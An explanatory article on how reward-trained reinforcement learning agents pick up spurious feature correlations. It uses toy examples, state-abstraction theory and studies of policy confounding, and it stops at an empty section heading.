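# Spurious feature correlations in reward-trained deep reinforcement learning

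## Learning from reward, and four ways to encode two features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward it receives after its actions. The agent tries actions without being given examples of correct behaviour, and training makes the ones that led to high reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the actions are chosen by a neural network, which can take raw input such as camera images. An image contains many features, and some of them may occur together throughout training. The reward does not identify which feature made an action right. An agent may therefore learn to rely on the background behind an object when only the object matters, and then fail when the two no longer occur together.

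### From pixels to actions

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment then moves to its next state and issues a reward. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the state from the observation. The two differ considerably when observations are images, because a camera picture is only a view of the state, often an incomplete one, and the agent has to extract what it needs from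 the pixels.

The *encoder* is the part of the network that turns an image into a short vector of numbers, the *latent code*. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on simulated control tasks with colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. Each frame is 21,168 numbers, and the latent code has 56. The policy network, or actor, turns the latent code into action probabilities. The *value function*, or critic, uses the code to predict the return that will follow a given action.

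Training changes the encoder through the critic and the actor. The critic predicts a return Q(z, a) for action a at latent code z. The agent acts and receives reward r, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the target r + γV(z′), where V(z′) is the critic's estimate of the return from the next image onward. The loss is the squared difference between the two. The algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight in the encoder, the gradient is the product of how much the loss changes with the latent code and how much the latent code changes with that weight. A feature of the image therefore shapes the encoder only to the extent that encoding it differently would change a predicted return or a choice of action. The actor also produces a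 gradient for the encoder, but this comes from the critic's predictions, which training has fitted to reward.

In reward-only training, every gradient that reaches the encoder comes from reward, though soft actor-critic, the algorithm Dunion and colleagues build on, also adds a bonus for keeping the actions varied. Like the reward, this bonus does not label any feature of the image.

Reward is a weak signal for training an encoder. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran soft actor-critic on six control tasks, using either images or a compact description of the simulated body's state. On the walking task, the mean return was 33 from images and 974 from the state description. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, it was 645 from images and 945 from the state description. The gap shows how hard it is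 to learn an encoder from reward, but not which features the encoder missed.

Many systems therefore add auxiliary tasks, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as additional predictions made from the latent code during training. The errors in these predictions also train the encoder. Yarats and colleagues, for example, trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent code, which pushes the encoder to keep whatever occupies many pixels, even if it is unrelated to reward. Findings about the latent code of such an agent may not hold for an agent that learns from reward alone.

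### An object and its background

In a small example of the problem, an image shows object A or object B, with equal probability, on a green or blue background. The variable o is +1 for A and −1 for B, and b is +1 for green and −1 for blue. The agent has two actions, one correct for A and the other correct for B. The correct action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The episode ends after one action, so the return equals the reward.

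The object is the *core feature*, which determines the right action in training and at test time. The background is the *spurious feature*, which is correlated with the object in training but does not determine the right action. The two match with probability ρ. *Matched images* show A on green or B on blue, and *mismatched images* show A on blue or B on green.

In training, ρ = 0.95, so out of 1,000 images, about 475 show A on green, 475 show B on blue, 25 show A on blue and 25 show B on green. Because o and b are always +1 or −1 and both average zero, their correlation coefficient is the average of their product, which is 2ρ − 1, or 0.9 in training. Two recurring test conditions use ρ = 0.5, which removes the correlation, and ρ = 0.05, which reverses it to −0.9.

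These probabilities follow the experiments of Dunion and colleagues, which are much more complex. In those experiments, the colour belongs to the object itself, object A goes with blue, and A and B are two builds of the same simulated body (for instance, a cart with a long or a short pole) that need different policies. Their episodes also last many steps, so an agent's earlier actions affect the images it sees later. The one-step example leaves out this effect.

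### Spurious correlation and correlation shift

The vocabulary comes largely from supervised learning, where each training image has a correct label. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) describes a spurious attribute as one that does not cause the label but may be related to it in the training data. For example, if most men in a set of celebrity photographs have dark hair, a hair-colour classifier trained on them may misclassify a blond man.

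Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more recently defined spurious correlation for reward-trained agents. Their paper, *Spurious Tool Use*, studies language-model agents that can call a search engine or run Python code and that receive a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Under their definition, a policy shows a spurious correlation when an irrelevant cue in the prompt greatly raises the probability of calling a tool that brings no advantage on the problem. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions that all carried a tag resembling a web-index reference, and on 500 mathematics questions without the tag. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the agent then called the search engine in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it, although the prompt contained the full problem both times. Relying on the cue does less harm here than in the example of the object and its background,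 because an agent can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly. An agent that follows the background on a mismatched image always takes the wrong action.

*Correlation shift* is a change at test time in how often two features occur together. The correlation may weaken, vanish or reverse. In the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues, a changed scene at the start of an episode is a shift in the initial-state distribution. The camera, the effect of each action and the rule for reward stay the same here. Every kind of image seen at test time also occurred in training, but in different proportions.

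Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, contrast this with diversity shift, in which features appear that training never contained, such as a purple background. They also give correlation shift a size between 0 and 1. With p for training, q for test and y for the label, their formula becomes, for a feature with separate values such as b:

D = ½ Σ_b √(p(b) q(b)) Σ_y |p(y | b) − q(y | b)|

The inner sum compares how strongly a background predicts each label in training and at test, and the square root gives less weight to backgrounds that are rare in either. The formula applies to the example if we treat the correct action as the label. Object A accounts for 95% of green images in training. That share falls to 50% at test if the correlation disappears, which gives D = 0.45, and to 5% if the correlation reverses, which gives D = 0.9. Diversity shift is zero in both cases.

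The value is deliberately 0.95 rather than 1. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) always includes at least one sample from the uncorrelated distribution in its classifiers' training set, because without one the problem is "ill defined as to what is the correct label".

### Four latent codes for the same images

An encoder trained on these images could represent the two features in several ways. A latent code is *disentangled* when it keeps the underlying features separate. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) defines this with derivatives, under which a small change in one feature must change exactly one unit of the code, and each feature must have a different unit. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) allows each feature a group of units, from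 which a linear formula recovers it.

The table gives four possibilities for the object and its background, with one or two units each.

| Latent code | A on green (47.5% of training) | B on blue (47.5%) | A on blue (2.5%) | B on green (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (o, b) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Mixed: (o + b, o − b) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Merged: o + b | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
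| Object suppressed: b | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In a *separate code* each feature has its own unit. In a *mixed code* the units respond to both features, but nothing is lost: half the sum of the two units is o, and half their difference is b. A *merged code* keeps only what the features have in common. It works perfectly well on matched images, where 2 means A and −2 means B. On mismatched images it is 0 both times, so that A on blue and B on green look identical to any policy that reads it, although they call for different actions. Finally, a network may encode a feature weakly or not at all, which makes it a *suppressed feature*. In the last row the object is suppressed, and A on blue has the same code as B on blue. (Suppressing the background instead would do no harm in this task.)

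The merged code resembles an older problem in neural networks, the superposition catastrophe. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with fruit. If a network adds its codes for two objects, a red apple and a green pear give the same sum as a green apple and a red pear. Adding loses information in both the merged code and the fruit example, but with the fruit it loses only which colour belongs to which object. The sum still encodes that red, green, apple and pear are all present.

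The word "entangled" can describe both mixed and merged codes. Dunion and colleagues write that an object's size and colour, if correlated, "will be encoded into the same feature" when an agent is trained to learn statistically independent features. When an unusual colour then appears, that feature changes, and the agent acts badly even if it had learned a good policy for the size. Whether this also happens to agents trained on reward alone is a hypothesis to test. The quotation also doesn't specify whether another unit preserves the difference between size and colour, and the table shows how much depends on that. Träuble and colleagues describe both kinds of code in models that learn from images without reward. They suggest that a learner might compress foot length and body height into one "size" factor, which would be a merged code. They also trained 180 models on images of simple objects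 with strongly correlated features, and the best-scoring model had two units that each mixed viewing angle with object size.

Correlation between features also makes the usual test for disentanglement, whether the units are statistically independent, misleading. In the example, the units of the separate code have a correlation of 0.9 in training because o and b do, while those of the mixed code have a correlation of zero for any ρ. A training method that penalises correlation between units would therefore favour the mixed code over the separate one. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the group behind the experiments of Dunion and colleagues, acknowledges that the field has no commonly used definition of disentanglement for correlated features and no metric for it. From here on, a disentangled code means a separate code, even if its units are correlated.

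### The same failure from different codes

Even with a separate code, a policy can behave badly if it relies on the wrong unit. A simple policy might multiply the two units' values by weights w₁ and w₂, add the results, and take A's action if the total is positive. With the separate code, this policy follows the object if the weights are (1, 0) and the background if they are (0, 1). With the mixed code, weights (1, 1) give a total of 2o, so the policy follows the object, and weights (1, −1) give 2b, so it follows the background.

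Funke and colleagues worked out a mild case of this for linear regression, using correct answers rather than reward. The task was to estimate two quantities with a correlation of 0.8, and each input contained one of the quantities plus noise. The best formula for the training data gave a weight of 0.81 to the quantity's own input and 0.14 to the other, since the other input's correlation with the quantity helps to cancel noise. The formula explained 91.9% of the variance in training and 87.6% once the correlation was gone. They treat the formula's output as the representation, so they count the drop as a failure of disentanglement. If the inputs are treated as the representation instead, the same drop is a failure of the readout.

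Three agents take the same action on each of the four images: one with a separate code and a policy that reads b, one with a mixed code and weights (1, −1), and one that never encoded the object. Their test rewards are equal under any correlation shift, so failure at test time does not show which code an agent has. The repair still depends on the code, because a new readout is enough if the object is present in the latent code, but otherwise the encoder itself has to change. Telling these cases apart requires testing whether o can be recovered from the latent code on mismatched images.

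This leaves several questions open. How strongly does reward favour the object over the background when the two conflict in only 50 of 1,000 images? Can an agent's own behaviour create such correlations in an environment that has none? When two features both predict reward, how do gradient updates divide the credit between them, and under what conditions would the same units come to encode both? Three separate questions are which of the four codes researchers have found in trained networks, how agents perform when the correlation disappears or reverses, and which changes to training separate features that reward does not separate.

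## Why reward does not say which feature matters

In the object and background example, at least two rules earn a high return in training. The object rule takes A's action whenever the image shows A, and B's action otherwise. It is right on every image, so its return is 1. The background rule takes A's action on green and B's action on blue. It is right on matched images and wrong on mismatched ones, so its expected return is ρ. The returns below are calculated for an invented task, not measured from trained agents.

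| Rule | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.95 (training) | ρ = 0.5 (no correlation) | ρ = 0.05 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Matched images memorised, random guess on the rest | 1 | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.525 |

The last row describes an agent that learns no rule. Suppose it trains only on matched images (ρ = 1) and stores the right action for each in a lookup table. The table then has entries for A on green and B on blue, but none for the two mismatched images. There are four ways to fill these gaps with definite actions. One gives the object rule, another gives the background rule, and the other two take the same action on both mismatched images, so they are right on one of them. All four earn exactly 1 in training. A neural network fills the gaps because it computes an action for any image, but the reward does not influence which actions it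 computes for the mismatched ones.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, states that a standard agent "cannot distinguish" core features from spurious ones that correlate with the best action in training. This is exactly true when ρ = 1 but too strong when ρ = 0.95, because the object rule then earns 0.05 more reward than the spurious rule.

Some familiar tasks come close to ρ = 1. In the video game Pong, the program controlling the opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so the heights of the two are almost perfectly correlated. In ordinary play, an agent can reach the maximum score by following either one. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that an agent that follows the opponent's paddle will miss the ball once the opponent behaves differently.

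An agent that learns by trial and error intervenes on its own actions and so learns what they do, but in the one-step example it cannot find out which feature causes its reward, because it never sets the background. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a conditional probability, which describes the cases where a variable happens to have some value, from an interventional one, which describes what happens when someone sets the variable to that value. A's action is right on 95% of the green images in training. If someone painted the backgrounds green regardless of the object, it would be right on 50% of them.

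The agent also does not see why the two features go together. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. Both depend on the sun and human activity, which the agent usually does not observe.

### What matched images leave undetermined

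A simple policy illustrates what training does not determine. Its log-odds of taking A's action are w_o·o + w_b·b, where w_o is the weight on the object and w_b is the weight on the background. The probability of A's action is then σ(w_o·o + w_b·b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

On a matched image o equals b, so the log-odds are w_o + w_b for A on green and −(w_o + w_b) for B on blue. In both cases the probability of the correct action is σ(w_o + w_b). On a mismatched image o equals −b, and the same calculation gives σ(w_o − w_b). The expected return is therefore

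J = ρ σ(w_o + w_b) + (1 − ρ) σ(w_o − w_b).

At ρ = 1 the second term disappears. The return then depends only on the sum of the weights, while behaviour on mismatched images depends only on their difference. Three policies with the same sum illustrate this:

| Weights (w_o, w_b) | Return at ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.524 |
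| (0, 4) | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.500 | 0.066 |

More training at ρ = 1 can raise the sum and bring the return closer to 1, but every split of the new sum still earns the same return. The split a network ends up with depends on its starting weights and the dynamics of the gradient updates.

Yang and colleagues' tool-use experiments are close to this case, since an agent could recognise a factual question by its content or by its tag. The expected reward on a prompt x was the sum of π(T | x) P(correct | x, T) over the available tools T. If two tools are equally likely to lead to a correct answer, moving probability from one to the other does not change this sum.

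Something other than reward seems to have determined which feature the model relied on. When Yang and colleagues replaced the search-like tag with tags that looked like program code, unnecessary searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points instead of 39, although the new tags predicted the question type just as well. The language model had probably learned before this training to associate some of the tags with searching.

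Reward did seem to affect whether a cue influenced the agent's choice of tool. Code-like tags attached to the mathematics questions had little effect on the use of Python. The agent had barely improved at mathematics during training, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well, though they compared just two kinds of task.

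### Why one exception in twenty may not be enough

At ρ = 0.95, the ambiguity is gone in principle because only the object rule earns 1. It is less certain that training will produce that rule.

An agent that follows the background but explores by taking a random action in 10% of episodes fails about 95 times in 1,000 episodes. Roughly half of these failures are random actions on matched images, and the other half occur on mismatched images, where the background rule is wrong. The wrong rule therefore loses about as much reward as exploration does. An agent that follows the object and explores at the same rate earns an average reward of 0.95, the same as an agent that follows the background without exploring.

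Successes on mismatched images are even rarer, at two or three per 1,000 episodes, because the agent succeeds on them only when it explores and happens to pick the right one of the two actions. With enough episodes, the background rule's errors would still become distinguishable from random ones, because they always occur on the same images instead of being spread evenly across all of them. But training has a limited length, and a policy that already earns 0.95 may look fully trained.

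*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as a theorem. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy for the true goal of reaching the cheese. In most mazes the two goals call for the same behaviour, so those mazes give no training signal against the proxy. Let α be the share of training mazes in which pursuing the proxy can lower the return by more than some amount C, on a scale where returns lie between 0 and 1. Let β be the larger share of such mazes after training. Suppose training stops at a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible.

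If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy meets that standard in training and still pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards, with a loss of more than βC. In the example, α is 0.05, so the background rule qualifies if a shortfall of 0.05 counts as good enough. It then loses half the return when the correlation disappears. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not which of the acceptable policies a network tends to learn. It also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes too. The paper's alternative, minimax regret, concentrates training on the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best policy.

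Long tasks can weaken the signal further. Imagine an episode of 100 steps with a reward of 1 for each correct action, in which the object determines the right action at a single step. If a mistake there has no later consequences, an agent that relies on the background loses 1 point out of 100, and only in the 5% of episodes with a mismatch. Its average return is 99.95 instead of 100. (A mistake that ends the episode would of course cost much more.)

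*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that an agent can treat similar situations as identical and lose only a bounded amount of value. An agent therefore loses little by ignoring a feature that changes the achievable return only slightly. How much return the agent loses when the feature matters is separate from how rarely the mismatch occurs.

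### What reward requires of an encoder

So far the policy has received o and b as separate inputs. An encoder has to produce them from pixels, and many different codes can lead to good performance. The theory of state abstraction specifies what these codes must have in common. An abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to a simpler description, which several states may share. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies the idea to deep networks by treating the latent code as the abstraction and the layers after it as the value estimator.

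Li, Walsh and Littman classified abstractions in 2006 by what two states must share before they may have the same description. The same three researchers restate the classification in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task). From the strictest to the loosest, the states must have:

- the same reward for each action and the same probabilities of moving to each group of states;
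- the same value for each action under every policy;
- the same value for each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, written Q*(s, a);
- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action.

Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions from the rewards it receives, reaches an optimal policy with any code of the first three types, but it can settle on a bad policy with a code of the last type, even though that code contains everything needed to act well.

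A small grid world from Walsh and colleagues shows why representing action values can require more features than choosing the best action. Each state consists of a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. An optimal agent never takes this action, so colour affects the action's value but not which action is best. A representation that preserves Q* must therefore include X, Y and colour. One that preserves only the best action needs only X, and neither needs the counter.

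The five types coincide in the object-and-background example because the episode ends after one action and the reward depends only on the object. The two images of A can share a code, and so can the two images of B.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, use the third type as their test of whether a representation is good enough. A representation is Q*-sufficient if

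φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.

The implication runs in one direction only. The encoder must give two states different codes when their values differ, but the codes may also carry extra information, and the implication does not restrict which unit holds which feature. The separate code (o, b) and the mixed code (o + b, o − b) therefore both pass. At ρ = 0.95, the merged code o + b fails because it is the same for the two mismatched images, and the code that keeps only b fails for a similar reason. At ρ = 1, the mismatched images never occur, so all four codes pass.

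The same conclusion follows from asking which features an encoder can ignore, a question Walsh and colleagues use to select features for new tasks. At ρ = 1, the encoder can drop either the object or the background, but not both, because either one alone distinguishes the two training images.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging State and History Representations* that training an encoder through its value estimates also produces a code of the Q* type, provided the estimates match the optimal values. A trained network that has not reached those values can have a code that fails the test, so this theory may not describe it. At ρ = 0.95, an agent with the merged code would have wrong values on one image in twenty and still earn about 0.975 if it guessed on those images.

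### Labels and image reconstruction

If every training image were labeled with the correct action, the usual loss on a matched image would be log(1 + e^(−(w_o + w_b))). This again depends only on the sum of the weights, so at ρ = 1 labels, like reward, do not determine how that sum is split between the two features.

At ρ = 0.95, labels are more informative than rewards. A classifier receives the correct action for all 50 mismatched images in 1,000, whereas the exploring agent takes the correct action on two or three of them. A reward of 0 also rules out the action taken. If there are only two actions, this identifies the correct one, provided the learning algorithm uses that fact, but if there are ten, nine remain possible.

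A robotics experiment shows that labelled actions do not remove the problem in practice. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. It should pull horizontally unless another book lies on top, in which case it should pull vertically. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with horizontal pulling. When tested in front of a white background, the policy succeeded in only 44% of trials, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. Success rose to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the training data, which is evidence that the background caused the failures.

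Requiring the code to reconstruct the image is stronger than requiring it to preserve Q*. Ni and colleagues show that, when the agent observes the full state, a code from which a decoder can recover the observation also preserves Q*. The reverse is not true, since a code containing only o preserves Q* but loses the background. At ρ = 0.95, perfect reconstruction requires different codes for all four images, which rules out the merged code and the code without the object. At ρ = 1 it rules out neither, because a single unit with the values 1 and −1 is enough to reconstruct both training images.

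Real decoders are also imperfect. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that variational autoencoders, a common type of reconstruction model, are sufficient for control when they reconstruct without error, but may not be when they make errors.

A code can also be trained to predict what comes next. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a code that is maximally informative about the next code, given the action, is sufficient for any reward function. But it has to retain everything predictable, including what the task doesn't depend on.

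They tested this and two other objectives in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit, training encoders on 50,000 steps of random play and then freezing them. An encoder trained to infer the agent's action from successive images captured the fruit poorly because the agent does not control the fruit. Agents using that encoder received less reward. Agents using the encoder trained on forward prediction did at least as well as agents that learned from reward alone. When they replaced the plain background with randomly generated coloured circles, agents trained from images on reward alone performed poorly. The circles changed at every step, so the poor performance shows how hard it is to find the fruit among distractions, not that the agents had learned a shortcut.

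None of these objectives identifies the feature that should guide the action. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) tries to split the learned representation into a part that causes reward and a part for everything else, which requires several additional losses.

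## How an agent's own behaviour creates correlations

In the object and background example, the environment fixes the probability ρ that the two features match, much as a dataset of labelled photographs would. The agent cannot change ρ because the episode ends after one action. In longer tasks, an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the policy partly determines its own training data. An untrained agent acts almost at random and sees many combinations of features. As it learns, it settles on a few trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that earn a high return. Features that were nearly independent at the start of training may always occur together on these trajectories.

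Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the way an agent's own behaviour creates correlations *policy confounding*. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Here the common cause is the policy, which influences both what the agent has already observed and what it will observe next.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small grid maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel to the far end, which has a green goal and a purple goal. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of 1, the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so the signal is still available later.

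An agent that wanders around the maze needs the signal until the end. Suppose instead that an agent always goes up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then takes the shortest path along that side. It only reaches the upper path in green episodes and the lower path in purple ones, so after the first move its location reveals the signal, and it can pick the right goal from its location alone.

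The ρ from the earlier example now depends on the policy. If the agent takes the upper path in a share q of green episodes and the lower path in the same share of purple ones, location and signal match with probability q. An agent that picks its path at random has ρ = 0.5, and one that has settled on the two separate paths has ρ = 1, although the rules of the maze are the same for both. The reward does not require separate paths, because each goal has other shortest routes. An agent whose routes overlapped would still need the signal.

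Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that updates the policy using only data the current policy has just collected. They then tested the agents in a version with ice in the middle, which makes an agent on the upper path slip to the lower one and vice versa. After a slip, the agent's location indicates the wrong goal, although the signal still indicates the right one. Averaged over ten runs, the return on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths. Agents could also have crossed between the paths in the original maze, so the ice did not take them anywhere they could not have reached in training.

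To check that the agents were ignoring the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the policy network the same stack of observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the opposite colour, and compared the action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced these probabilities in the top right cell, late in the maze. By 100,000 steps this influence had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start of the maze. The test examines only the network's output, so the encoder may still have kept the signal in the latent code after the policy stopped using it.

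### Which variables a policy needs

The theory behind the example concerns representations that keep only some of the observed variables. In the maze, the full state s_t is the history of locations, signals and actions up to step t, and a representation Φ(s_t) is a subset of the variables in that history.

A representation is *Markov* if it contains enough to predict the reward and the next representation, whatever state the agent is in and whatever action it takes. Formally, for all states s_t and s_{t+1} and all actions a_t,

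R(s_t, a_t) = R(Φ(s_t), a_t) and

Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s_t, a_t) = Pr(Φ(s_{t+1}) | Φ(s_t), a_t).

Here R is the reward, T is the probability of moving to a state, and the sum runs over all states s′ with the same representation as s_{t+1}. This is the strictest of the five types of state abstraction described earlier. A Markov representation is *minimal* if removing any one of its variables would make it non-Markov. In the maze, the minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

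A *π-Markov* representation has to make these predictions only where the policy π actually goes. With S^π for the set of states that π visits, the conditions become

R(s_t, a_t) = R^π(Φ^π(s_t), a_t) and

Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s_t, a_t) = Pr^π(Φ^π(s_{t+1}) | Φ^π(s_t), a_t),

for all s_t and s_{t+1} in S^π and all actions with π(a_t | s_t) > 0, where the sum now covers only visited states. The representation is *π-minimal* if it cannot lose a variable and remain π-Markov. For an agent that follows the two separate paths, location alone is π-minimal after the first move. A policy that never leaves the starting cell needs no variables at all, because its reward and its next state are always the same.

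Proposition 1 of Suau and colleagues states that for every policy π and every minimal representation Φ\*, there is a π-Markov representation that uses only variables from Φ\* in each state π visits, and sometimes fewer of them. Such a representation exists because Φ\* makes correct predictions in all states, including those π visits. It can use fewer variables when π never takes an action that is the only way into certain states, because it no longer needs variables that matter only in those states. In the maze, the settled policy never reaches the lower path with a green signal, so its representation doesn't need to distinguish green from purple there.

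A representation that leaves out variables in this way depends on the policy. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1, but if someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1. A representation is confounded when such an intervention changes the reward or next representation it predicts. According to Theorem 1 of the same paper, any π-Markov representation with fewer variables than a minimal Markov one is confounded. If it were not, its predictions would hold in every state, which would make it Markov. The minimal representation would then contain an unnecessary variable, which is a contradiction.

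A π-minimal representation can even consist of a variable that is irrelevant to the task. In another of the paper's grid worlds, the agent sees its location and a step counter and has to reach a goal while avoiding penalty cells. If the agent always starts in the same place and takes the same actions, the counter determines its location, so the counter alone is enough to choose every action. It would be useless to an agent that moved at random.

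These results show that a smaller representation is sufficient for a given policy, but they do not show that a neural network will learn that representation. They also address only which variables a representation keeps, and do not cover how its units combine them. A code that keeps only the location corresponds to the suppressed object in the first section's table, and the theory does not predict a merged code.

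### How broad the training data must be

Two other tasks in *Bad Habits* test the same idea. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. Its current observation does not show whether it has the key. Early in training, it moves almost at random, so its location does not show this either. Once it consistently follows the best path, it always has the key by the time it nears the door, so its location is enough to tell. At test time, it starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step, so it does not need memory. Its best path stays in the top row, which makes the row irrelevant until an obstacle forces the agent into the bottom row.

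PPO showed the same rise and fall in test return on all three tasks. DQN (deep Q-network), which learns the values of actions from a buffer of past experience, performed optimally in both the training and test versions. The buffer contains data from many earlier policies, including the nearly random ones from early in training, so it still includes the combinations that the current policy no longer visits. When Suau and colleagues reduced the buffer from 100,000 experiences to the most recent 10,000, DQN's test return also fell. This result is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison between PPO and DQN, which differ in many other ways.

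Adding random actions improved generalisation in some environments. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer generalised when it kept taking a random action 10% of the time, and PPO generalised when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Added randomness also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door, probably because the Key2Door agent starts close to the key, so a few random moves rarely take it to the door without the key.

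Trial and error can produce broader data than demonstrations do. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with training on a motion planner's demonstrations, using models that control a robot arm from images and written instructions. The arm covered more of its workspace, with more varied gripper orientations, during reinforcement learning than it did when controlled by a model trained on the demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning agent also recovered from failed grasps, which the demonstrations probably did not contain.

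### Subtracting the value of the state

A policy-gradient method such as PPO samples actions and changes the network's weights to make each sampled action more or less likely. The size and direction of the change depend on a score, the simplest being the action's value, Q(s, a). Most implementations use the *advantage*, A = Q − V, where V is the average value of the state under the current policy. Subtracting V makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected update.

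Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the advantage also weakens policy confounding. Suppose a representation Φ gives several states the same description. Let p be the share of one state-action pair among all the pairs with that description, and let Q̃ be the average value of the others. The value estimate for the description is then V = pQ + (1 − p)Q̃, and subtracting it from Q gives

A = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃).

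The factor 1 − p is smaller for more common pairs, so their updates shrink, while updates from rare pairs keep most of their effect.

Suau illustrates this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Training starts in cell 2, and cell 6 is next to the door. If the representation contains only the location, the advantages of moving right from cell 6 are:

| Probability of taking the best action | Visits to cell 6 with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
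|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The raw values are 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. Training on raw values keeps strongly reinforcing moving right from cell 6, almost always when the agent has the key. Moving right without the key scores 0, so it produces no update. When the agent is trained on the advantage instead, the reinforcement from successful visits almost disappears as the policy improves, and a rare visit without the key makes moving right clearly less likely.

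This effect depends on small samples, because both scores would give the same update if every batch contained all situations in their true proportions. The advantage also cannot correct anything if the agent never reaches cell 6 without the key, and in the last row it almost never does.

Suau trained PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, on the three tasks from *Bad Habits*, using either advantages or raw values. The agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on raw values did poorly in the test versions. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 or 1,024 helped the raw-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

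This seems to contradict the earlier paper, in which PPO failed even though it normally uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the effect of the factor 1 − p. In Key2Door, PPO did well at test time without this rescaling and poorly with it.

A difference in the agents' behaviour could also explain the Frozen T-Maze result. The agents trained on raw values settled on one path for each signal, while those trained on advantages kept using several. Location therefore predicted the signal less well in the advantage-trained agents' data, whatever weight each sample received. The experiment does not separate this effect from the reweighting in the theorem.

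The theorem also assumes that the estimate of Q uses the full state, as an estimate from observed returns does. If a network estimates Q from the same incomplete representation, the theorem no longer holds as stated. Suau does not claim that the advantage guarantees a representation based on causes, or that the findings extend beyond these three tasks, which were designed to expose the problem.

### Timers, scoreboards and level backgrounds

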